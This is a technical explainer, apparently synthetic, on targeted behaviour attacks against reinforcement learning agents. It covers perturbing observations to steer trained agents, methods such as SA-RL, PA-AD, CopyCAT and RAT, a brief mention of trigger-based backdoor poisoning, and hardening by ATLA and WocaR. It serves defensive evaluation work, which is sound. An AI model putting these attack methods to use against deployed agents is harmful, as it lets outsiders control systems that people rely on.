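# Using targeted behaviour attacks to evaluate and to harden reinforcement learning agents

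## What a targeted behaviour attack is, and what a test with one can show

A targeted behaviour attack makes a trained reinforcement learning agent carry out a behaviour chosen by an attacker. The attacker usually does this by slightly altering what the agent observes, such as a few pixels of a game screen or the position readings of a robot arm, without changing the agent's program. Researchers run these attacks against a finished agent to see how easily an outsider could steer it, and during training so that the agent learns to withstand them. This training is much more useful if the agent also withstands attackers it has never encountered, and testing that requires further attacks.

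Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the agent picks an action $a$ based on the environment's current state $s$, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r$. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In nearly all the work on attacks, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

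### An attacker between the environment and the victim

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and the attacker is the algorithm that alters its observations. Most researchers describe the two with the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The model adds an attacker $\nu$ and, for every true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may show in its place. At each step, the attacker sees $s$ and picks a false state $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The victim sees only $\hat s$ and chooses its action based on it. The environment then moves on from the true state $s$, which the attacker has not changed. Zhang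 and colleagues give the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The car plans its route from the wrong position, but a wall in its way stays where it is.

The set $B(s)$ usually contains every state that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$, the attack budget, in each coordinate. The size of $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret without its units. Zhang and colleagues apply it to normalised readings in their robot tasks, while *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies it to raw readings, so each task has its own budget.

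An attacked victim behaves exactly like an agent with a different policy. That composite policy is

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a|s)=\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s|s)\,\pi(a|\hat s),$$

the victim's responses to the false states, weighted by how often the attacker shows each one. No weight in the victim's network has changed. It follows that the attacker can only call up, in state $s$, something the victim would already do in some state within the budget of $s$.

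For example, suppose an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It steps right if it sees a position below 0.5 and left otherwise, so without interference it hovers around 0.5. An attacker who can shift the position the agent sees by at most 0.1 wants to hold it near 0.6. When the agent is at 0.59, the attacker shows it 0.49, and it steps right. At 0.60, the lowest position the attacker can show is 0.50, so the agent steps left. The agent therefore moves back and forth between 0.59 and 0.60 for as long as the attack lasts. At 0.9, the attacker can't change what the agent does, because it can only show positions from 0.8 to 1.0, and the agent steps left at all of them.

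Suppose further that the task gives full reward at every position within 0.15 of 0.5. An agent at 0.6 then earns full reward at every step, so a tester who looks only at reward will conclude that the attack does no damage. The tester will conclude the same about every other attacker with this budget, since none of them can move the agent outside a range of about 0.4 to 0.6. The agent therefore gets a perfect robustness score even though an attacker decides its position within that range.

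### Attacking as a reinforcement learning problem

On a line one can find the right false states by hand. For a walking robot with a neural network policy one cannot, and the attacker has to learn them. What makes this practical is that, as long as the victim stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Its observation is the true state $s$. Its action is the choice of $\hat s$. The victim becomes part of the environment, because what happens next depends on how the victim reacts to $\hat s$ and how the world reacts to the victim:

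$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Both factors on the right are fixed, so this is an ordinary transition rule. Adding a reward for the attacker makes the problem a Markov decision process with an optimal policy, which is by definition the best possible attacker of this victim. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 for an attacker that receives $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$.

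A year later Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the lemma into a working attack. A second neural network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation. The program clips the result to keep it within $B(s)$, the victim acts on it, and a standard learning algorithm updates the attacker's network from the record of what happened. This training requires running the victim a great many times, but not access to its weights or gradients. The guarantee of optimality holds for an exact solution but not for a neural network, which is why they put "optimal" in quotation marks.

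A small experiment in the same paper shows that the weakness does not come entirely from the oddities of neural networks. Even a policy that is optimal when observations are true can be easy to mislead. Zhang and colleagues solved a grid maze exactly, using a table instead of a network, and let the attacker show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its own. The agent reached its goal easily without an attack, but repeatedly ran into a trap when attacked.

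For a targeted attack, one swaps $-r$ for a reward of the attacker's choosing; in the toy case, one point for every step within 0.01 of position 0.6. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, restate the lemma for a reward that they learn from human preferences. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, prove a version for an attacker that has no reward function at all and only wants the victim to imitate a target policy $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$. The attacker's aim is then

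$$\min_\nu\; \mathcal D(\pi\circ\nu,\;\pi_{\text{tgt}}),$$

where $\mathcal D$ measures how far apart two policies are. For a broad class of such measures, a further network that learns to tell the attacked victim's behaviour from the target's can supply the missing reward, and the problem is again ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Neighbouring attacks, and the first targeted ones

Much of the research on altered observations concerns reward-minimising attacks, in which the attacker wants only to lower the victim's reward $r$. Formally, this is the special case of a targeted attack where the attacker's reward is $-r$. The difference matters when the attacker wants something that the victim's reward does not measure. Bai and colleagues imagine a robot that collects coins. An attacker that minimises reward steers the robot away from the coins, but may never find the behaviour a safety engineer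 would worry about, which is walking into a bomb. Yamabe and colleagues give the example of an attacker that slows a self-driving car at a particular crossing to cause congestion.

The earliest targeted attack was narrower than this. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lured agents playing Atari video games to one chosen state, and called this the enchanting attack. Using a model that predicts future screen frames, their attacker sampled 2,000 action sequences and refined the best ones into a plan. It then altered the current frame to make the agent take the plan's first action, and planned again from wherever the agent ended up. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached the chosen state, regardless of how it got there or what it did next. In three of five games, more than 70% of attempts succeeded when the chosen state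 lay within 40 steps. The attack did worse in the other two because random enemies made the frame predictions less accurate.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the attacker a goal to pursue for the whole game. They took agents that had learned to win at Pong and placed a perturbation network in front of each. They then trained only the perturbation network, treating the pair as one agent whose new task was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Without an attack, the eight victims scored around 100 such hits in 40,000 frames by accident. Under attack, they scored about as many as agents trained for the new task from the start. Yamabe and colleagues list this work among the attacks that lure a victim to one state, but that seems wrong, because hitting the centre repeatedly is a way of playing. Tretschk and colleagues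 point out that a reward can encode a target state, but also many other kinds of goal.

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) extended the target to any policy. For each action in an Atari game, it computes one fixed mask in advance. Adding that mask to the newest frame makes the victim take the action, almost regardless of what the frame shows. During play, the target policy picks an action and the attacker adds the matching mask. To test whether the behaviour carried over, the researchers chose target policies that score higher than the victim and checked whether the victim's score rose to match. In one setting, the victim took the intended action about 85% of the time, but its score still fell short of the target's. With stronger masks, it took the intended action more than 99% of the time and the scores matched. An attacker can therefore control most single actions without reproducing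 the target's overall behaviour, presumably because a few wrong moves at the wrong moments change the course of the game. This is a reason to read some "targeted" results with care. *SEBA* (2025), for example, counts an attack as a success when one component of the victim's action falls within a chosen interval, which is much less than controlling its behaviour.

All these attackers act on an agent that has finished training, whereas poisoning happens while the victim is still learning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. In a recent example of poisoning, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker trains a robot's policy to respond to a trigger in its observations with one of four driving commands: stop, straight, left or right. The result closely resembles a targeted behaviour attack,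 but the attacker created the weakness, and a defender who controls the training can keep such an attacker out. The weaknesses that matter for hardening arise in training that no one has tampered with.

In a related attack, every observation is truthful, but the attacker changes what the victim encounters, such as an opponent's moves in a game. This alters the true state, so the state-adversarial model no longer fits. The main idea still applies, because a fixed victim is still part of the attacker's environment.

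### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim, including the network's weights, and can compute which small change in the input would most change the output. Yamabe and colleagues distinguish two attackers who know less. The black-box attacker sees the policy's inputs and the actions it outputs, while the no-box attacker sees only the inputs. Usage varies between papers, and "black-box" can mean anything from unlimited queries to almost none.

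The labels also don't separate the access needed to train an attacker from the access needed to use it. Tretschk and colleagues needed the victim's gradients to train their perturbation network, but each attack then took a single pass through that network. CopyCAT is white-box in its main form. In a preliminary black-box version, Hussenot and colleagues computed masks on four substitute agents and then queried the real victim to select the best ones, which worked, though less well. Yamabe and colleagues' no-box attacker still trains on the running victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* trains its attacker only on prerecorded safe runs of the task, possibly from another controller, and never queries the victim. The access labels describe what an attacker knows, but all of these attackers can also alter the victim's observations at test time, which in practice might mean hacking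 a sensor.

### What success and failure prove

The logic of testing by attack comes largely from work on image classifiers, where researchers learned it from a long series of defences that failed soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) begin with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, nobody can say what would refute a claim of robustness. They then call robustness a negative goal, because establishing it requires showing that no attack within the threat model succeeds, but a tester can run only some of those attacks.

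A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but an attack may fail either because the agent is robust or because the attack is poor. In the toy case, the failure at 0.9 is conclusive because one can check every position the attacker might show. Uniform random noise of up to 0.1 fails to hold the agent near 0.6, and the agent drifts back towards 0.5. This second failure doesn't show that the agent is robust, because another attack can hold it near 0.6.

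Real agents show the same thing on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks with the same budget on one simulated four-legged robot. Without an attack, the robot earned an average reward of 5,687.

| Attack on the four-legged robot | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 5,261 |
| Push the action as far as possible from the normal one | 1,759 |
| Follow a specially trained estimate of future reward | 268 |
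| Learned attacker | −872 |

A tester who used only random noise would have reported a loss of about 7%. The strongest earlier attack made the robot stop, while the learned attacker made it walk the wrong way. Each figure, including the one in the last row, is only an upper limit on the reward the agent would earn against the worst possible attacker. The same group's 2020 paper reports a similar pattern for a two-legged walker, which earned 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise and 914 under the strongest attack the group had.

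Tests with targeted attacks can mislead in the same way. Besides their perturbation network, Tretschk and colleagues tried a simpler attack that computes each altered frame separately. It imposed the desired action 86% to 95% of the time on the five Pong agents they had trained themselves, but only 49% to 61% of the time on three publicly released ones. The perturbation network also steered the public agents, although the simpler attack's results had made them look much more robust than the other five.

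A defence can cause such failures by blocking the route that a standard attack takes without removing the weakness. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard suite of attacks on a defended image classifier succeeds at most 52% of the time, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeds more than 85% of the time. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a check on the attack itself, in which the tester runs it on a version of the defence that is vulnerable by design. If the attack misses that known weakness, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

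Carlini and colleagues also hold that a white-box evaluation covers black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This is true of the best attacker at each level, because a white-box attacker can always ignore its extra knowledge. It doesn't mean that every white-box method is stronger than every black-box one. The learned attacker in the table used no gradients and beat attacks that did.

An attack's apparent success also needs checking. The attacker has to stay within its budget, and the first version of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" evaluation made a mistake here because it chained several attack stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. A targeted attack also needs a baseline, because a victim may do some of what the attacker wants without any attack, as the Pong agents did with their hundred accidental hits.

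### Hardening, and how a later attack can differ

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. For a reward-minimising attacker the ideal is

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\nu\;\mathbb E_{\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the policy that does best when the attacker does its worst. Even on paper this is awkward. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, among policies that look only at the current observation, there may be none that is best in every state at once, because guarding one state can mean giving up reward in another. In practice the inner minimum is whatever attacker the designers manage to train, with all the doubts about weak attacks that this brings.

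For targeted attacks Yamabe and colleagues write the defender's problem as

$$\min_\pi\; -J(\pi)+\lambda\Big(\max_\nu \mathbb E_{\pi\circ\nu}[R_{\text{tgt}}]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[R_{\text{tgt}}]\Big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the reward on the victim's own task when nobody attacks, $R_{\text{tgt}}$ is the attacker's reward, and the bracket is the most that any attacker could gain by attacking. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary performance the defender will give up for robustness. The defender does not know $R_{\text{tgt}}$, so the attacker used in training is a guess at the one the agent will face. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly separates the attacker that the designers imagine during training from the actual one, which appears only at test time.

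A wrong guess about the attacker's aim can create a new weakness. Suppose the designers harden the agent on the line against the attacker that holds it near 0.6, and training lowers the agent's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. That attacker can now bring the agent no further than about 0.5. Without an attack, the agent hovers at 0.4 and still earns full reward. By both measures, the hardening has worked. But an attacker with the same budget and the opposite aim can now pull the agent down to about 0.3, which is outside the rewarded band and was out of reach before the hardening.

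Transfer of hardening is robustness to attacks other than the one used in training. A later attack can differ from the training attack in five respects, singly or together:

- Its aim. The new attacker may want another behaviour, or want to lower reward where the old one wanted a behaviour.
- Its method. Two attackers with one aim can search for false states quite differently, say by computing each one separately or by learning a policy for the whole episode.
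- Its budget. In the toy case an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can hold the original agent near $0.5+\epsilon$, so position 0.9, safe at a budget of 0.1, falls at 0.4.
- Its access. Hardening against an attacker that sees only observations leaves open what one with the victim's weights could do.
- Its retraining. An attacker that stopped learning when the victim's training ended has adapted to earlier versions of that victim. A retrained attacker learns against the hardened agent as it now is, either from scratch or from where the old attacker left off, and so has the chance to find weaknesses that the hardening left or created.

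## Training against a learned attacker that lowers reward

Twice between 2020 and 2022, two research groups built an attacker stronger than any before it, tested it on agents hardened by earlier methods, and then trained new agents against it. These attackers try only to lower the victim's reward.

Most of the experiments use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent reads joint angles and speeds, sets the motor torques, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The attacker may change each normalised reading by at most 0.075 on Hopper (one leg), 0.05 on Walker (two legs) and 0.15 on Ant (four legs). The victim agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps.

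### Smoothing the policy

The usual way to harden an image classifier is to train it on attacked inputs. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO agents, using a simple gradient attack to alter the observations in half or all of the training steps. Hopper's reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when half of the steps were attacked, and to 6 when all were, even though the attack was weak. It searched for the false state with the lowest estimated value, but such a state doesn't necessarily trigger a bad action in the true one. When Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of training again a year later, the Hopper agent learned its task and earned 2,755 without an attack. The strongest attack still reduced its reward to 291, compared with 636 for an agent with no hardening.

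In 2020 the group therefore took the attacker out of training and smoothed the policy instead. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ the same quantity under the best possible attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

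The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how much two distributions over actions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. So if no permitted false state changes the agent's action distribution much, no attacker can do much damage. But with $\gamma$ at 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest single-step reward, while no attack can lower the agent's return by more than 200 times that reward. The inequality therefore adds information only when false states shift the action distribution by less than about 1%. It gives a reason to expect smoothing to help, without usefully estimating how much.

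A PPO policy draws each action from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. For such policies, the difference between two action distributions comes down to the distance between their means. SA-PPO (SA stands for state-adversarial) adds this distance to the ordinary PPO loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\kappa\cdot\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

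The sum runs over the states that the agent visited, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Gradient ascent cannot find the inner maximum if it starts at $\hat s=s$, because the two means coincide there and the gradient is zero. One version of SA-PPO adds random noise to move the search away from this point, and it finds a bad false state that may not be the worst one. The other version uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on how far the mean can move across all permitted false states, and training lowers this bound.

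With convex relaxation, the lowest reward under any of the group's attacks rose from 734 to 1,224 on Hopper and from 914 to 2,076 on Walker, with little or no loss of clean reward. But too much smoothing lowers clean reward, which fell to 1,436 at the largest $\kappa$ that Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper in 2021. The penalty treats all states alike, so it slows the agent's reactions even where a quick reaction matters.

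### SA-RL and ATLA

Later papers call the learned attacker of 2021 SA-RL. It is a network that earns $-r$ whenever the victim earns $r$. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 attackers against each agent they tested, varying settings such as learning rates, and reported the lowest reward the agent earned against any of them. All of these count as retrained attackers.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained SA-RL with 216 settings against an unhardened Walker in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. Only one setting brought the Walker's reward below 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, about what it earns without an attack. A tester who trained a single attacker would almost certainly have called this Walker robust.

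Against SA-PPO agents on Ant, SA-RL lowered the reward to 2,511, while the best of the older attacks lowered it only to 3,412. The figures for Walker are harder to interpret. SA-RL lowered an SA-PPO Walker's reward to 2,908, but in 2020 the same group had used a simpler attack to lower the reward of an agent with the same clean reward to 2,076. If the two are the same agent, none of more than a hundred learned attackers lowered its reward as far as the older method had.

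Alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA, puts SA-RL into the training loop. Each round has two halves:

1. The attacker's network stays fixed. The agent acts on altered observations, and PPO updates the agent from the rewards it earns.
2. The agent's network stays fixed. The attacker alters observations in a fresh batch of episodes, and PPO updates the attacker using $-r$.

The agent learns only from the false observations. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the true states in its updates and got worse agents.

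While the attacker stays fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem. Each observation is a distorted view of the true state, and earlier observations help the agent work out that state. In the grid maze where the attacked agent kept running into a trap, a solver for such problems found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack. Solvers of this kind can't handle a walking robot, so the group used an LSTM, a neural network with memory. The strongest version of ATLA also includes the SA-PPO smoothing, and in later papers "ATLA" refers to this version.

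On Ant, much of the improvement came from smoothing. Under the strongest of six attacks, an ordinary PPO agent earned −872, ATLA without memory earned 33, ATLA with memory 716, and ATLA with memory and smoothing 3,765. SA-PPO, which trains without an attacker, reached 2,511. On Walker, however, smoothing added only 20 points to the 3,219 that ATLA with memory earned.

### PA-AD, and what it left of the earlier gains

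SA-RL has to choose a change to every reading, which means 111 numbers at each step on Ant and thousands of pixels in a video game. But a false state matters only through the action it triggers, and there are usually far fewer actions to consider. Sun and colleagues built their attack, PA-AD, on this fact. It has two parts, a "director" that learns and an "actor" that doesn't. At each step on a MuJoCo robot:

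1. The director, a network, reads the true state $s$ and picks an action $\hat a$ for the victim to take.
2. The actor uses the victim's weights to look for the permitted false state that brings the victim's action closest to this choice, $\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\|$.
3. The victim acts on $\hat s$, the environment moves on, and the director learns from the reward $-r$.

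For victims that choose at random among a list of actions, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them that way as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always lies at the edge of what the budget permits, so always pushing this far does not weaken the attack. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best false state, but the actor in the experiments takes a single gradient step and can miss it.

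PA-AD needs the victim's weights and SA-RL doesn't, but a designer hardening an agent already has them. Against unhardened agents, PA-AD lowered Hopper's reward to 160, compared with 636 for SA-RL, and Ant's to −2,580, compared with −872. SA-RL remained stronger on HalfCheetah. PA-AD was also easier to train, since about a fifth of the 216 settings brought Walker's reward below 2,000.

Sun and colleagues then ran PA-AD against the agents hardened by the other group's methods. They also replaced SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating loop and called the result PA-ATLA. In the table below, MAD is the attack that pushes the action as far as possible from the normal one, and RS follows a specially trained estimate of future reward. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes. Because training results vary widely, the researchers trained 21 agents with each alternating method and reported the one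 with median robustness.

| Robot | Training | Clean | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
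| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

A fair measure of what hardening achieved is the hardened agent's lead in reward over the ordinary PPO agent under the same attack. On Walker, ATLA's lead was 2,577 points under SA-RL but only 420 under PA-AD, so it kept 16% of its lead. SA-PPO kept 13%. On Ant, ATLA kept 60% and SA-PPO 38%, but ATLA's reward there was still only 220 under PA-AD, 96% below its clean reward. On Hopper, ATLA's lead barely shrank, from 1,136 to 1,072, and SA-PPO's grew.

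PA-ATLA recovered most of the lost reward on Ant and a little under half of it on Walker, while doing about as well as ATLA under SA-RL. On Hopper, the agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1,529 under the older SA-RL. Testing this agent only with PA-AD, the supposedly stronger attack, would have overstated its worst known reward by about 1,000 points.

### The price of alternating, and how it can go wrong

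Alternating training needs fresh episodes for both halves of a round. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this requires twice as many interactions with the environment. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on the same hardware in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. On Hopper, SA-PPO took 2 million steps and 3.0 hours, while ATLA took 5 million steps and 5.6 hours. On Ant, both took 10 million steps, but SA-PPO took 8.9 hours and ATLA took 12.8.

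A thorough test can take far more computing time than training the agent. Sun and colleagues needed almost five hours to train a single SA-RL attacker for Ant, so training a hundred would take nearly 500 hours.

Training can also cycle, because the attacker and the agent each adapt to an opponent that is about to change. In the earlier example of the agent on the line, the agent earns full reward between 0.35 and 0.65. Suppose the attacker can shift the position the agent sees by up to 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker that pulls upwards can hold the agent near 0.7. Training then lowers the threshold to 0.4, and the same attacker can get the agent no further than 0.6, where it earns full reward. The next attacker pulls downwards and holds the agent near 0.2. Training raises the threshold to 0.6, and pulling upwards works again. Each update is a sensible response to the current opponent,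 but no threshold is safe in both directions, so the cycle can continue forever.

It is less clear whether this happens on real tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that their training takes longer with an attacker but "does reliably converge". However, the agents they saved during training improved unevenly. After each fifth of its training, Walker earned 882, 1,744, 739, 2,550 and 3,239 under the RS attack, and Hopper lost over 900 points in the last fifth. This could be cycling or the usual noise of reinforcement learning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a new implementation of ATLA that starts training with a small attack budget and then increases it. The paper treats this schedule as important for convergence, although the original ATLA had no such schedule.

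An agent can also overfit to its training opponent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the extreme case of an attacker that never updates. The agent may learn to defeat that attacker but remain vulnerable to others. It also begins to visit states that the attacker never trained on, where the attacker may behave erratically and be less useful for training.

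ATLA and PA-ATLA keep updating the attacker, but its type stays the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may adapt to that type, and their results fit this. On all four robots, ATLA did better than PA-ATLA under SA-RL, and PA-ATLA did better than ATLA under PA-AD. The differences under SA-RL are small, so any overfitting is mainly in ATLA. Liang and colleagues noticed that PA-ATLA's Walker moved by jumping on one leg. They suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker, though an ungainly gait is weak evidence by itself.

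### WocaR: estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues avoid both problems by training without an attacker. Their method, WocaR, estimates how much reward the agent would lose to the best possible attacker and trains the agent to lose less.

They illustrate the aim with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Without an attack, both routes earn the same reward. Smoothing may keep the agent's actions nearly unchanged under attack, but next to the bomb a very small deviation is enough to reach it. The better defence is to take the other route, which requires the agent to learn how an attacker could exploit each situation.

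The first step is to find the actions that an attacker could trigger in a state $s'$:

$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')=\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s')\}.$$

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural network of useful size. WocaR again uses convex relaxation, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each motor torque. The resulting box contains every action the attacker could trigger and some it couldn't.

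Next, WocaR trains an additional network $\underline Q$ to estimate the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the standard rule for learning action values, except that it assumes the next action is the most damaging one the attacker can cause. The rule needs only recorded steps of the form $(s,a,r,s')$, which ordinary training already produces. Liang and colleagues proved that the rule converges to the true worst-case value when it uses the exact set of such actions.

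The policy then trains on a sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first is the ordinary loss, and the second favours actions with a high $\underline Q$. The third is the smoothing penalty from SA-PPO with a weight for each state,

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the value of the best action and that of the worst. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. WocaR therefore smooths most where a wrong action would cost most.

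In theory, the oversized box makes the estimate pessimistic, so the true worst case can't be lower than the estimate. This guarantee doesn't hold in the experiments, because $\underline Q$ is a trained network and 50 steps of gradient descent find its minimum only approximately. Liang and colleagues did find that the estimate followed the reward they measured under PA-AD during training, though on a different scale.

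WocaR's Walker agent earned 4,156 without an attack, 3,770 under SA-RL and 2,722 under PA-AD. In the same three conditions, its Ant agent earned 5,596, 3,822 and 3,164, and its Hopper agent earned 3,616, 2,390 and 2,579. Under PA-AD, WocaR earned 21% more than PA-ATLA on Walker, but only 6% more on Ant and 2% more on Hopper. The difference was larger on Hopper under SA-RL, where PA-ATLA earned 1,529. WocaR trains against neither attacker, so both results measure how well its hardening transfers, and its Hopper agent doesn't have PA-ATLA's large gap between the two attacks. WocaR also took the least time of the methods compared, at 2.3 hours on Hopper and 8.7 on Ant.

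The smaller margins deserve little weight. Sun et al. and Liang et al. each trained an ATLA Walker agent for 2 million steps and attacked it with PA-AD, but one agent earned a reward of 516 and the other 1,544. In addition, PA-AD was the strongest attack available when Liang et al. tested WocaR, just as SA-RL had been when Zhang et al. tested ATLA.

### Steering that leaves the reward intact

None of these tests measured whether an attacker could steer the victim into a chosen behaviour. A Walker that earns a reward of 3,770 under attack has kept moving forward, but it might be moving in a crouch or on one leg, and an attacker might be able to choose which. Zhang and colleagues' attacker made Ant walk backwards, but only because walking backwards lowers its reward.

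PA-AD already contains most of what a test based on targeted behaviour attacks needs. Its director picks an action, and its actor makes the victim take it. Only the director's reward, $-r$, ties the attack to lowering the victim's reward. If the director were instead rewarded when the victim crouched, PA-AD would be a targeted behaviour attack. Bai and colleagues later rebuilt ATLA and WocaR around attacks of this kind, as RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR.

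The original hardening may not carry over to attackers with other aims. ATLA and PA-ATLA train against an attacker that gains nothing from steering the agent unless this lowers reward, and WocaR's worst-case value also does not account for steering that does not lower reward. Only smoothing resists every change of action, whatever the attacker's aim. But WocaR weights its smoothing by $w(s)$, so it smooths least in states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward, and those states may be the easiest for an attacker with another aim to exploit.

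## How the RAT attack steers robot arms into chosen behaviours

Bai and colleagues converted SA-RL and PA-AD into targeted behaviour attacks and tried them on simulated robot arms. Even with a perfect reward function for the attacker's goal, the converted PA-AD succeeded in only 1% of episodes in one scenario and 39% in another. The converted SA-RL succeeded in 75% and 40%.

Both attackers have to discover the behaviour by trial and error, and they can only try what they can trick the victim into doing. If no early trial comes near the behaviour, the attacker learns very little from the reward. Bai and colleagues instead propose RAT, an attack that separates finding the behaviour from imposing it. A target policy, which the RAT paper calls the intention policy, learns the behaviour by controlling the robot directly. The attacker trains at the same time, learning to make the victim act as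 the target policy would.

### Learning the target policy from comparisons

RAT doesn't need a ready-made reward function for the behaviour, because it learns one from preference labels. A labeller compares two short clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, each a sequence of states and actions, and marks the better one or a tie. A neural network $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$, the reward model, gives every step a reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choice probabilities, then predicts the label:

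$$P_\psi[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r_\psi(s_t^0,a_t^0)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r_\psi(s_t^0,a_t^0)+\exp\sum_t\hat r_\psi(s_t^1,a_t^1)}.$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. If the clips total 3 and 2, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being the preferred one. Training adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=-\mathbb E\big[\,y(0)\log P_\psi[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]+y(1)\log P_\psi[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]\,\big],$$

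where the label $y$ puts weight 1 on the preferred clip, or 0.5 on each if they tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first clip and 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second.

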